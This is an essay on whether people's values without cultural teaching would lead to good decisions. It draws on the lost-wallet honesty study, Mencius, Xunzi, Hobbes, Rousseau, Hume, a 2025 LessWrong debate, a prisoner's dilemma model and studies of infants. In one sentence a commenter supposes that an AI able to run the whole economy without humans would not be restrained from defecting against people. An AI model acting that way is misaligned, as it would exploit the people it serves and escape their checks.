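# Would human values without culture lead to good decisions?

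## The question and its older versions

It is often hard to tell where a particular human motive came from. Some motives, such as hunger, pity and the wish for other people's approval, have an inherited basis. These are innate drives, even when people learn what to hunger for or whose approval to want. People acquire other motives through teaching, imitation, praise, blame, stories and institutions. Cultural shaping is the effect of these influences on a person's values, and unprocessed values are what the person would care about without it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone who decided by their unprocessed values would decide well.

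Confucian thinkers in China were arguing in the fourth century BCE about whether human values without culture would lead to good decisions. The question came up again in November 2025, in an exchange about following one's own values instead of taught morality. Taught morality here means the messages a society spreads about what people ought to value and do. One camp thinks it often distorts what people care about, while the other thinks human nature is harsh without it. Both camps cite slavery, conquest, Nazism and Maoism as evidence. The answer also affects which human values an AI system should serve.

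### A lost wallet

A man hands a wallet to a hotel clerk, says he found it around the corner and is in a hurry, and leaves. The wallet is a transparent card case, so the clerk can see some cash, a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Should she write to the owner or keep the money?

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), used 17,303 wallets to test whether staff at hotels, banks, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries would try to return lost property. Staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets with no money in them and 51% of those holding the local equivalent of US$13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried US$94.15, and the rate rose to 72%. Of 299 people who guessed the American results, 64% thought that more money would mean fewer returns and only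 18% correctly guessed that it would mean more. Among 279 academic economists, the figures were somewhat better, at 49% and 29%. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2025*, people get back about twice as many lost wallets as they expect to. Scientific American cautioned that the experiment tested employees at a counter, and that someone who finds a wallet alone on the street may act differently.

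Cohn and colleagues explain the clerk's choice by the gain from keeping the wallet, the effort of writing an email, concern for the owner, and dislike of seeing herself as a thief. To separate the last two, they put a key in some wallets, which was useful to the owner but worthless to the clerk. Staff reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key, so some staff were apparently thinking of the owner. The evidence that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves is weaker because it comes from surveys. Respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key made no reliable difference.

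Concern for a stranger who has lost his key looks like sympathy, which is distress at another's suffering, or pleasure at another's good, that a person feels without consulting a principle. Nobody can be a thief without rules about property, so the dislike of being a thief looks more like an internalized norm, a social rule that a person has come to care about for its own sake. The experiment can't show where either motive came from, because everyone in it was an adult who had grown up in some culture, and average return rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries.

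### What "unprocessed" and "good" can mean

People who talk about unprocessed values tend to switch between three meanings. One, the inborn reading, refers to the values people are born with, before any learning. It is the most literal meaning and the hardest to apply, because a newborn cannot return a wallet and an adult who had learned nothing could not do a hotel job.

One reading, which might be called the felt reading, is that unprocessed values are whatever an adult now feels drawn to, regardless of origin. The clerk's flinch at the word "thief" counts, even if she learned it from her grandmother. The endorsed reading includes everything she cares about except the social rules she does not endorse on reflection. It would drop the rule about found money if she thinks the rule is silly but keep it if she endorses it, so this reading can leave a great deal of culture in place.

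"Good decision" is just as ambiguous. A decision can be good because it serves the agent's own values, because it is good for everyone it affects, or because it is right by a standard independent of both, such as a divine command or a duty that binds people regardless of their wants or the consequences.

Suppose the clerk is behind on her rent, feels nothing for the owner, and has a strong dread of stealing that she learned at home. On the felt reading, she returns the wallet because the dread outweighs the money, which serves her current values and is good for the owner. Now suppose she thinks about the dread and decides it is left over from a strict childhood and she has no reason to keep it. On the endorsed reading, she takes the cash. She has done well by her own values, but the owner has lost his money and his key, and if there is an independent duty to return lost property, she has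 broken it. Another clerk, who feels a strong pull towards the cash but endorses being the sort of person who helps strangers, would take the cash on the felt reading and return the wallet on the endorsed one. So the answer can be yes to one version of the question and no to another, and some of the older disagreements look different once the versions are separated.

### Mencius and Xunzi

Mencius, who taught in the fourth century BCE during a long period of war between the Chinese states, held that human nature is good. In his best-known argument, he imagines someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He claimed that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents, win praise from neighbours or stop an unpleasant noise. The suddenness matters because it leaves no time to calculate. Eno (2016), in his translation *Mencius*,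 adds that the claim concerns how everyone would react, and that Mencius does not say what they would then do. Someone could therefore feel compassion and still not help the child.

Mencius thought there were four such reactions, which he called sprouts. Compassion can grow into benevolence, shame into righteousness, deference into propriety, and the sense of right and wisdom into wisdom. He sought to grow them by extension. King Xuan of Qi had spared a frightened ox on its way to slaughter, while his wars and taxes ruined his subjects. Mencius asked him to notice that his subjects were suffering as the ox was, and to extend his compassion to them.

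Mencius used "nature" to mean what a thing becomes in an environment healthy for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. Orange trees bear fruit by nature, though most orange seeds never germinate. The existence of wicked people therefore does not refute Mencius, who compared them to a mountain that looked barren only because people had felled its trees and animals had grazed off the new shoots. This definition risks being circular, since a healthy environment could simply mean one that produces good people. The entry replies that Mencius also made testable claims, such as that hungry and frightened people show less compassion.

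Mencius was optimistic about human nature, but he still thought people needed teaching. He said that people with full stomachs and warm clothes but no instruction "come close to being animals". If the question is about inborn values, then, his answer is that they point the right way but are not enough to decide by.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought human nature led people to act badly. In *Selections From Xunzi*, he argued that people are born with a love of profit, with hatreds and with a desire for pleasant sights and sounds, and that following these leads them to snatch from each other and fight. He reasoned that a hungry man who lets an elder eat first acts against what he feels, so his restraint must have come from outside him. Xunzi compared moral training to steaming and forcing a warped piece of wood until it is straight. In his account, desires without limits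 led to struggle, then to disorder and exhaustion, so the ancient kings, who hated disorder, created ritual to set each person's share. Against Mencius, he argued that nature is what nobody has to learn, so ritual and moral principles, which people do have to learn, are not part of it.

The hungry man is a weaker example than Xunzi needs. It establishes that one of the man's desires conflicts with yielding. It leaves open whether he also has an unlearned motive on the other side, such as affection for the old man. There is a further puzzle about how the first sages became good with nobody to teach them. Part of the answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, is that their rituals worked because they matched distinctions that human beings draw by nature, and that an arbitrary code would have failed. That concedes something to Mencius. (Some scholars doubt that Xunzi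 wrote the chapter on human nature at all.)

The same entry stresses that the two men defined "nature" differently and that both thought everyone could become good, so their disagreement can seem to be only about words. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Human Nature and Moral Education in Mencius, Xunzi, Hobbes, and Rousseau*, argues that the real issue is whether morality emerges when people reflect for themselves in ordinary supportive conditions, or whether someone has to impose it on them. Xunzi reported that he once spent a whole day thinking and got less from it than from a moment of learning. Schwitzgebel seems right that the disagreement is substantive, since the two views imply different ways of bringing up a child.

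Xunzi thought outside influence could make people worse as well as better. He wrote that a man who lives among liars becomes a criminal without noticing. Mozi, an earlier critic of the Confucians, told a story about how far such influence can go. King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, and his subjects ate only one meal a day to please him, until they could not stand without a cane.

### Hobbes, Rousseau and Hume

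Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people with no government over them. They want many of the same scarce things, and nobody can count on anyone else's restraint, so even a person of modest wants has a reason to strike first. Some people also want glory. The result is a war of every man against every man, with no stable farming or industry. The argument depends mostly on distrust, and it would hold even if only a few people were cruel. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to keep everyone in awe, along with regular instruction from the pulpit for common people, whose minds he likened to clean paper. The essay *Taming Human Nature?* contrasts Hobbes, for whom egoists can live in peace under the right incentives, with Xunzi, who thought a stable order had to change what people are like.

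The wallet results fit poorly with a simple version of Hobbes's view. Cohn and colleagues found that security cameras and onlookers did not help to explain why clerks returned fuller wallets more often, as they should have if fear of punishment kept the clerks honest. A Hobbesian can answer that the clerks had lived all their lives under police and courts, and that the habit of honesty persists when no one is watching. That may be right, and Xunzi would expect the same.

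Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the opposite picture in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). His natural man is idle, finds food easily, and has two main motives, self-preservation and pity. Trouble begins with *amour-propre*, self-love that depends on comparing oneself with others. Society strengthens it until it becomes vanity and a craving for luxury.

Schwitzgebel objects to treating either picture as human nature. Biologists do not remove an ant from its colony to find out how ants naturally behave, and children who grow up starved of human contact may lack language and fear people. He proposes to call a trait natural if it arises through normal development in a normal, nourishing environment, without anyone imposing it, and he admits that "normal" involves a value judgement. If he is right, the inborn reading has a problem, because a person raised without any culture would be damaged, and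 we could learn little about human nature from their choices.

Rousseau's book on education, *Emile* (1762), has the same difficulty. The tutor encourages Emile to find his moral impulses for himself, but to protect them he has to manage nearly everything the boy experiences. Emile must believe that only things frustrate him, never other people's wills. When he becomes vain, the tutor stages humiliations to correct him. By early adolescence Emile loves his sister as he loves his watch, which Schwitzgebel finds disturbing and hardly natural. A defender of Rousseau could say that the tutor was only counteracting a corrupt French society. Even so, keeping culture out of one boy took a full-time adult and constant staging, which is also a form of cultural shaping.

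David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) divides the virtues into natural and artificial ones. Kindness to children, generosity and compassion are natural because the motive exists before any convention, and each act does some good by itself. Justice, by which Hume meant mainly respect for property, is artificial. He asks why someone should repay a loan. "Because it is just" will only move a person who has already learned to care about justice, so there must be an earlier motive. Self-interest often favours keeping the money. Concern for the public interest is too remote to move most people, and the public has no stake in a secret loan. Goodwill towards the lender may be absent if he is an enemy, and gives little reason to repay a miser who will never use the money. Since no natural motive covers all the cases, Hume concludes that the motive grew out of a convention. People found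 that each did better when all left one another's possessions alone, and they gradually adopted the practice without exchanging promises, much as two men rowing a boat settle into a common stroke.

Hume's division fits the wallet example well, with concern about the owner's key on the natural side and the dislike of being a thief on the artificial side. He thought any lasting society would need the artificial rules, so they were not arbitrary. He also thought the benefit of justice comes from the whole practice, even though a single act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, may help nobody. Someone who decided case by case, out of pity alone, might therefore treat a friend well and a rich stranger badly, and if everyone did the same the practice would collapse.

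### From what people want to what is good

Hume warned that writers on morals move from claims about what *is* the case to claims about what people *ought* to do without explaining the step. His warning would still apply even if psychologists established exactly what people value before culture reaches them. Cottingham's *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls* (1983) gives the example of bullies, who want to torment the weak. The philosopher Mary Midgley had argued that everything people want must have something good about it, or they could not want it. Cottingham replies that the bully's pleasure does not count in favour of bullying and in fact makes it worse. A strict utilitarian would instead count the pleasure as a small good that the victim's pain outweighs, but would agree that the bully should stop. On either view, the bully's wanting to do it does not make it a good thing to do.

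Appeals to what is "natural" contain the same hidden step. In a weak sense, the word covers whatever people do, including the sexual abuse of children, so it implies nothing about what is good. In a strong sense, calling something natural recommends it, so the speaker has assumed the value from the start. Midgley accepted the strong sense and based her argument on needs. People do badly without company and close ties, she argued, and a moral view that ignores this will fail them. Cottingham grants that needs matter more than wants, but objects that facts about needs describe tendencies with many exceptions, and that people can redirect even strong drives towards a goal they think worthwhile, as a nun does when she gives up having children.

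What could fill the gap depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Moral realists hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone cares about, and moral antirealists deny it. (Scholars of Xunzi have a related dispute over whether he thought the sages discovered the right way to live or constructed it.) A realist can say that unprocessed values and taught morality are both mistaken, but she then has to explain how anyone could check, since nature and culture together formed the judgement she checks with. An antirealist who complains that taught morality distorts people's values has to mean that it leads them away from something they care about themselves, since he denies that there is an independent moral truth. That something might be their idealized preferences, meaning what they would want after correcting errors, learning more and reflecting. He can still oppose the bully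 as fiercely as any realist, on behalf of people he cares about.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a good decision. If a good decision is one that serves the agent's own values, then what the clerk wants largely determines what she should do, and she can go wrong mainly by misjudging how to get it or by misreading her own wants. If the decision has to be good for everyone it affects, her wants are only part of what matters, and following them works only if they include enough concern for the wallet's owner, a man she has never met. She knows him only as a name on a card, whereas the child in Mencius's example is in plain view.

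## The 2025 exchange over following one's own values instead of taught morality

The exchange began on 2 November 2025, when the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Human Values ≠ Goodness* on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post has 75 comments on GreaterWrong (2025), another site that carries the forum's posts. Wentworth argued that what people care about differs from what they call good. He advised readers to keep the taught rules they need, drop the others, and act on what they care about.

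### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth says people can find out what they value by imagining various things and noticing which of them they yearn for. He calls the feeling "yumminess". He gets it from imagining a great night of dancing, or a mathematical theory of the inner structure of minds that works on real systems such as image generators. He gets it more weakly from imagining himself alone on his balcony at night, watching the city. The method is fallible, because people sometimes think they value something a lot and later realize that they hardly do. It also takes some care. When Wentworth first imagines the theory, he feels a slight aversion because he has tried to build one and failed. He feels the yearning only when he sets that aversion aside and pictures the finished theory.

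He learned about goodness differently. Parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films told him that it was good to share, to obey authority, not to steal and not to pick his nose. So he uses "Goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value, which amounts to taught morality. He thinks people spread these messages for a mixture of reasons. Rules against stealing help people trust each other, so nearly everyone gets more of what they want. Rules about cleanliness come mostly from people who are easily disgusted and want others to be cleaner. Rules about respecting one's elders look suspiciously convenient for parents and teachers, and other rules are political. Wentworth calls all these messages together a "memetic egregore". Memes are ideas that pass from person to person, and an egregore is an occultist's term for a spirit that a group creates by believing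 in it together. He means a body of ideas that survives because it spreads well, whether or not it benefits the people who hold it.

Taught morality and people's values overlap. Love for a child or a spouse is a very large part of what most people value, and a large part of what others tell them to value. But when the two conflict, Wentworth thinks the teaching usually fails to change what people yearn for, and people "tie themselves in knots". For example, many societies have told gay men not to be attracted to men. The men were still attracted to men, but they also felt shame or the loneliness of hiding.

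Wentworth would like to tell everyone to ignore taught morality, but he expects some people to do it stupidly, so he warns them with an invented character called Albert. Albert notices that taught morality doesn't match his values, throws all of it out, and does whatever appeals to him in the moment. In one version he has little empathy and cheats people whenever it is convenient, then is surprised when they shut him out. In another he doesn't think ahead and is broke within a few years. He may also ignore authority until he is unemployed or in prison, or ignore hygiene until he is very sick. Wentworth compares taught morality to Chesterton's fence, named after the writer G. K. Chesterton, who advised people not to remove a fence until they knew why it was there. Wentworth thinks people should check each part of taught morality for usefulness and keep the parts that serve their values in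 the long run, even those they don't like now. He thinks they should then drop the rest, and not look for clever reasons to keep it just because dropping it is frightening.

This is the felt reading of unprocessed values, in the terms used for the hotel clerk, and a good decision is mainly one that serves the person who makes it. One commenter complained that the post only told people that what they want differs from what society expects, and that they should plan ahead, both of which everybody knew. A forum moderator who had highlighted the post replied that it had made them think that people who agonize over whether they are good are often asking whether others would approve of them, a social worry that feels like a moral one.

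### Learned values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, thought Wentworth had left out internalized norms. His comment described a twelve-year-old girl who loves the look of a crop top with giant sweatpants, which she has copied from older teenagers and celebrities she admires. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. At night she arranges her pillows in a way she finds cosy and has never mentioned to anyone. The outfit comes from a social norm she has internalized, kindness is a norm she hasn't, and the pillows are a desire she has independently of any norm. Byrnes thought Wentworth had contrasted only the last two. If the girl looks inward, her taste for the outfit will feel entirely her own, and she will be insulted if someone says she likes it only because she is copying people.

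Wentworth accepted the example. He replied that the outfit is one of the girl's values if picturing it stirs the yearning by itself. If she mostly feels anxious about fitting in, or longs to be liked, the outfit isn't one of her values, though being liked may be. He doesn't think it matters where a value came from. He wants to exclude only cases where people act as if they value something, or tell themselves they do, without feeling that yearning.

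The distinction is sensible, but the girl would have trouble applying it because she has never worn the outfit when nobody admired it. She could wait until her friends move on to another fashion and see whether she still wants to wear it. But if she lost interest, she still wouldn't know whether she had only ever wanted approval, or whether approval had led her to really like the outfit for a while.

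Other commenters doubted that valuing something feels like yearning at all. One values helping sick friends on reflection, but finds the thought of buying a friend's groceries and leaving them on the doorstep mostly annoying. Another cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in, but feels almost nothing when thinking about it. Wentworth can answer the groceries example as he did with his theory, by picturing the friend fed and recovering instead of the drive across town. He could perhaps answer the room example by imagining losing the room.

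A third example, about relationships, is harder for him. A new relationship is more exciting than one that has lasted ten years, even to someone who cares much more about the old one. The reply in the thread was that chasing the feeling is short-sighted, and people should plan for more of it over their whole lives, even if that means doing some things they don't enjoy. This treats a ten-year relationship as a means to later pleasant feelings, which isn't how most people in one would describe it. Feelings also fail as a guide when they conflict. Someone who can save either his son or ten strangers may feel strongly drawn to both, and the commenter who raised this case thought a person's values were whatever settles such a choice. Settling it usually takes reflection, and culture passes on the conclusions of people who have reflected on similar choices.

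The most thorough criticism of the post was that it sorts values in two ways at once. Wentworth's "human values" are the ones that show up as a certain feeling, while "goodness" is the set that came from other people. The commenter compared this to dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix, when many machines are both and many are neither. Byrnes's example of the girl covers three of the four combinations: her outfit is taught and felt, her parents' kindness is taught and not felt, and her pillows are felt and untaught. The room to sleep in could be the fourth, since people care about it without anyone teaching them to and without much feeling.

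The same commenter thought Wentworth's advice was safe only because every adult who might take it had already absorbed a great deal of culture. They compared his readers to a commune that lives "free from modern civilization" near a town, growing its own vegetables but depending on the town for security, health care and tools. The moderator replied that a person's values and taught morality can shape each other and still be distinct, and that one is more the person's own. By the end of the conversation, though, the moderator was less sure about the post.

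The moderator is right that two things can shape each other and remain distinct, as a river and its banks do. But the commenter's point limits what Wentworth can claim, because he is defending the feelings adults have now, most of which culture has partly shaped. If people who follow those feelings generally behave well, their upbringing may be part of the reason, so we can learn little from their behaviour about inborn values.

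According to another commenter in the thread, the brain keeps revising what a person yearns for, drawing mostly on social feedback, imitation and stories. Albert therefore loses the use of some rules and also much of what would have shaped his later wants. A man thinking of leaving a strict religious community has to consider both what he yearns for now and what he would come to want after ten years outside it, and he can't learn the second by introspection.

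### The convert, the addict and the gay man

If learned feelings count as a person's own, so do the feelings of a fanatic. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out to Wentworth that some Communists yearned for communism so strongly that they endured hardship and even torture for it. Wentworth agreed, and said that once an idea can trigger such feelings directly, it has become part of the person's actual values. He compared this to heroin, which can also overwrite what someone wants. In his view, people's existing values usually give them reason to avoid such a change, but once it has happened, they have no particular reason to undo it, at least from their own point of view.

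This is awkward for him to grant, because in the same reply he said that he would be "real damn paranoid" about letting taught morality decide what counts as valuable. But his test catches only teaching that people repeat without feeling its pull. If they have fully absorbed a doctrine, it will pass. A man who feels ashamed of loving men can use the test to get free of what his village taught him. But if a man's party has taught him to long for the destruction of its enemies, he will look inward and find that longing, and it will pass the test.

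Another commenter illustrated the same weakness with two men whom society condemns. One is so addicted to heroin that nothing else he imagines appeals to him as much. The other is gay. Both want something very badly, live among people who disapprove, and may hate themselves for it. The commenter argued that Wentworth's account treats the two cases identically, as conflicts between a man's values and taught morality, and that any adequate account has to distinguish them. To show that the argument didn't depend on a more favourable opinion of gay men than of addicts, the commenter said that the difference would remain if the gay man were replaced by someone with a sexual fetish the commenter disapproved of.

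Wentworth told Albert to think about the long term, and by that standard the heroin addict and the gay man should get different advice. Heroin tends to destroy the health, money and friendships on which an addict's other values depend. Most of the gay man's troubles come from other people's disapproval, and a relationship with a man might satisfy him for the rest of his life. This answer works less well if the addict no longer yearns for health or friends, because then he has few other values for the drug to damage. If he also had a safe and cheap supply, Wentworth's remark about overwritten values would imply that he has no particular reason to stop.

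The commenter's own solution was to look at what each man wants to want. The addict is right that he wants to be free of his craving. The gay man may also say that he wants to be rid of his desires, but he is wrong about himself. This matches most people's judgement of the two cases, but both men would sincerely say the same thing, so the solution needs a way to tell which of them is mistaken. One could ask what each man would want if the disapproval stopped. The gay man's wish to change would probably fade, whereas many addicts would still want to quit. That is a question about idealized preferences, and neither man can answer it by noticing what he yearns for.

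A related case in the thread involves no moral teaching. Alex came out of a bad childhood convinced that doing a certain thing would keep him safe. As an adult he knows this is false and would delete the conviction if he could, but he still feels a strong pull towards the thing. On the felt reading, it is one of his values. The endorsed reading should easily exclude it, but as set out for the hotel clerk, that reading removes only social rules, so it would have to be extended to private mistakes like Alex's.

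### Dai's sadist

Dai then asked about someone who enjoys torturing animals, but whose parents and neighbours have all taught him that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, torturing animals is among this man's values, and the prohibition is taught morality. So it seems he should obey the prohibition only if this helps him in the long run, for instance by letting him torture more animals later. Dai asked whether he had understood the view correctly.

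Wentworth first answered that the sadist has practical reasons to hold back, since other people care a lot about animals and he presumably wants to keep his friends. Wentworth then considered a world in which practically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, and accepted that those people should, by their own values, torture lots of them. He thought this conclusion was controversial mostly for stupid reasons, because people badly want their own values to be the one true universal good. The moderator agreed and added that someone who opposes sadism will be at odds with the sadist and may have to fight him. A third participant would give the sadist simulated animals to torture and stop him from touching real ones, because the participant's own values included protecting them.

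The conclusion depends heavily on the words "by their own values". It follows almost by definition if a good decision only has to serve the agent's values, but if the animals count too, the sadists are deciding terribly. Wentworth seems from this exchange to be a moral antirealist, so he can oppose the sadist, or Cottingham's bully, without thinking that either has made an error.

The change from one sadist to a world of them also matters more than Wentworth's reply suggests. Other people will protect the animals from a lone sadist, but in a world of sadists nobody will. On Wentworth's view, all that can then be said on the animals' behalf is that people like us would object if we existed there. Some readers will accept that, and others will take it as a sign that the view is wrong. It's hard to see what further argument would change either group's mind.

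Dai drew a lesson from this kind of deadlock in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which he published within two weeks of Wentworth's post and partly in response to the argument about it. He compares metaethics, the study of what values and morality are, with cryptography. As an intern at a software company, he had to attack a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented, and he broke it quickly despite having no experience of that kind of work. Cryptographers have many experiences like this, so they learn to distrust their own inventions and tell each other never to "roll your own". Philosophers can rarely refute a theory so clearly. A critic can usually only derive a consequence that most people find repugnant, and the other side can accept it, as Wentworth did with the sadists. Dai objects to putting a new theory to serious use while it is still so uncertain,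 though not to thinking one up. He counted Wentworth's post as an example of this because it offered the theory as advice to readers who might not examine it carefully.

Several commenters on Dai's post questioned the comparison. A programmer who gives up on a home-made cipher can use a standard one that experts have attacked for years without success. Ethics has no such standard theory, so it isn't clear what people should do instead. Another commenter defended Dai's suspicion of people who calmly accept repugnant conclusions. Such people often regard their calm acceptance as a mark of rationality, the commenter wrote, but much of ethics rests on reactions such as repugnance, so ignoring them discards evidence.

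Under Wentworth's post, the moderator told Dai that people need some ethical framework to get through the day, but accepted the advice to be less confident. That is probably as much as the comparison justifies. The clerk with the wallet can't wait for philosophers to agree, but she can still notice that returning it is sound on nearly every view, while torturing animals is sound on very few. Dai similarly treats both his feelings and taught morality as possible sources of his real values, and tries to keep his options open.

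Nina Panickssery, another LessWrong writer, blamed some of the trouble on the phrase "human values". In her comments she argued that a moral realist can just say "goodness", and that an antirealist can talk about their own preferences, the preferences many people share, or the preferences they would like others to adopt. Someone who says "human values" leaves it unclear whether they are a realist or an antirealist. The phrase sounds like a description, but people also use it to recommend things, as when they say that an AI should be aligned with human values. They rarely mean to include the values of Hitler or a serial killer. Another commenter asked why goodness, if it is independent of anyone's feelings, should match what humans actually value. Panickssery agreed that it need not, and that a realist could use a separate term for the preferences most people share. She thought "human values"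 was a bad choice for that term because it makes people sound more alike than they are.

In Wentworth's descriptive sense, Hitler's values are as human as anyone's. This doesn't contradict his post, since he never claims that human values are good, and he says in the title that they are not the same thing as goodness. But he tells readers to attend to other people's actual values as well as their own, and that advice needs a limit if some of those people are sadists.

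### Cooperation without teaching

Only Albert suffers in his story, so one commenter asked Wentworth about a different Albert, who ignores taught morality and comes out ahead while someone else suffers. The commenter saw much of taught morality as society's way of getting people to cooperate. On this view, anyone who abandons it while others keep it can do very well by defecting, which means taking advantage of people who are cooperating.

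Wentworth said that he would ask Albert whether he usually likes it when other people do well, and whether he feels terrible after cheating someone. Most people would answer yes to both. If Albert is a sociopath, Wentworth would wish him luck in pursuing his own values, but would also try to stop him, because Wentworth wants other people to have good lives too. Another participant found this incoherent and argued that it would be better if society tricked all sociopaths into behaving well. Wentworth replied that misleading people about their own values is deeply wrong by his values, and that in his experience people who distort the truth for a good cause nearly always end up harming it.

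The first commenter did not believe that most people would dislike harming others without being taught to. In most times and places, people considered wars of conquest glorious. Slavery and serfdom were common, and the commenter claimed that the early Christians built the first orphanages and that people before them had usually disposed of orphans. The commenter concluded that human nature without moral teaching is "quite nasty by default". In the commenter's view, we do feel empathy, sometimes deeply, but mainly because generations of our ancestors had it drilled into them, and it probably wouldn't last if the drilling stopped.

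This is close to Xunzi's position, but the evidence has a weakness that Xunzi's example of the hungry man did not. A society in which people consider conquest glorious teaches them to think so. A soldier who comes home proud of the towns he has burned may be acting on his untaught nature alone, or also on twenty years of songs about heroes. The examples therefore show that many people have lived comfortably with terrible cruelty, but we would need the historical record to tell whether the cause was too little moral teaching or the wrong kind.

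Wentworth similarly replied that taught morality doesn't reliably favour cooperation either, because many other pressures affect which messages spread, and people have taught very different things at different times. He asked why anyone should defend all of it rather than drop most of it and work directly on getting people to cooperate. He also repeated that he doesn't object to empathy that culture instilled, so long as people really feel it.

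The commenter said that, from experience, the feeling that something is good tends to follow what helps other people, while the feeling of yearning tends to follow what helps oneself, so the two are not equally unreliable. The commenter also distinguished two readings of Wentworth's proposal. If he wants the moral messages that everyone hears to focus more on unselfishness, he is proposing an ordinary reform of morality, to which the commenter had no objection. If he wants everyone to stop listening to "morality radio", as the commenter called these messages, he has to explain what will keep people from defecting. Police and money are possible substitutes, but the messages already prevent some defection.

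As a partial explanation, another commenter in the thread said that defection seldom benefits people because they can't reliably escape enforcement, small groups notice and remember cheats, and a person alone is much weaker than people who work together. The commenter warned that none of this would restrain an AI that could run the whole economy without human help.

Wentworth returned to the subject on 11 November because he was tired of people hearing any criticism of taught morality as a recommendation to defect. His follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), recounts an old debate about religion. A believer asks what will stop people from robbing and murdering each other if they reject God. An atheist answers that most people don't much want to hurt others, and that everyone benefits from laws against theft and murder. A cleverer believer points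 out that low-trust countries have such laws and are still miserable, and that a society works far better when most people share a faith that keeps them honest even when they could get away with cheating. A cleverer atheist replies that people can keep what is useful in the Bible without approving of the slaughter at Jericho. Wentworth then repeats the debate with taught morality in place of religion, and the arguments run the same way.

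The comparison is fair to both sides, and Wentworth jokes that the argument would go on for several hundred more rounds. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the cleverer believer's claim is empirical. Testing it would mean finding out whether people who give up the package stay honest, and whether their children do.

The cleverer atheist also says that people can't get rid of the bad parts without rejecting the whole, but that they can keep the good parts without most of the rest. These claims seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is that people should stop treating the package as an authority and then take back individual rules on their merits. A reader, Trinley Goldenberg, asked under the follow-up how anyone would do that. Today's dominant moralities won out because they spread better than their competitors. A set of rules chosen only for being good might lose to one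 that spreads better, so a reformer would have to build one that is good and also spreads well.

### An illustration with a prisoner's dilemma

Both sides of this argument used the terms "cooperate" and "defect", which come from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. A version with invented numbers helps separate the effects of sympathy from those of internalized norms. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A person who cares only about their own payoff will defect whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two such people end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

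Now suppose they feel some sympathy, and each gives the other's payoff a weight *w*, where 0 means not caring about the other person and 1 means caring about them as much as about oneself. The choices are then worth the following amounts.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *w* |

When the other person cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 + 3*w* is at least 5, which requires a *w* of at least 2/3. When the other person defects, 5*w* must be at least 1 + *w*, which requires a *w* of at least 1/4. So cooperating is at least as good whatever the other person does only if *w* is at least 2/3. That much concern is plausible between friends, but it is a lot to expect for a stranger who has lost his wallet.

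A mildly sympathetic person, with a *w* of 0.3, does better to cooperate if the other person defects and to defect if the other person cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.3. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3.9 and defecting 5. This happens because cooperating with a defector lowers the sympathetic person's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers it by 2 and raises the other's by only 3.

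An internalized norm can correct this by making defection feel bad. Against a cooperator, defecting is better by 5 minus 3.9, or 1.1, so a felt penalty of 1.1 makes cooperating equally good, and any larger penalty makes it better. A person with no sympathy would need a penalty of 2. In general, the penalty has to be at least 2 − 3*w*, so a stronger norm can make up for less sympathy. Someone who enjoys the other's losses has a negative *w*, and at −0.5 the penalty would have to be 3.5.

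Norms can also do damage. A person with a *w* of 0.8 would cooperate without any norm. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 5.4 to them and defecting is worth 5. But if their society has taught them to feel a thrill of glory worth 0.5 when they beat somebody, defecting is worth 5.5 and they will defect. Wentworth worries about this sort of case, where a small amount of bad teaching outweighs a large amount of sympathy.

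The commenter worried about people whose sympathy is weak. Wentworth would let such people keep a felt cost of 1.1, even if they learned it at school, because he counts learned feelings as their own. But if everyone stops spreading the message, their children may grow up with the sympathy and without the norm. Whether those children treat a trusting stranger decently would then depend on how large *w* is in people who were never taught the norm, and neither Wentworth nor the commenter had any evidence of its size.

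## Infants and children who grew up with little teaching

Wentworth and his critic disagreed about how people would treat strangers if nobody taught them to behave well. Babies have had hardly any moral teaching, and psychologists have studied for about twenty years whether they already care how others behave.

### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden block with large eyes tried to get up a hill and slid back. On its third attempt, either a second block (the helper) pushed it up from below or a third block (the hinderer) pushed it down from above. The infants watched both endings in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one each infant would reach for. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper, and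 so did all twelve six-month-olds. Twelve babies choosing at random would all pick the helper about once in 4,000 tries.

The preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the Climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, which suggests that the infants didn't just like blocks that push things upwards. The researchers also added a bystander that neither helped nor hindered. Infants chose the helper over the bystander and the bystander over the hinderer, so they seemed to like the helper and dislike the hinderer.

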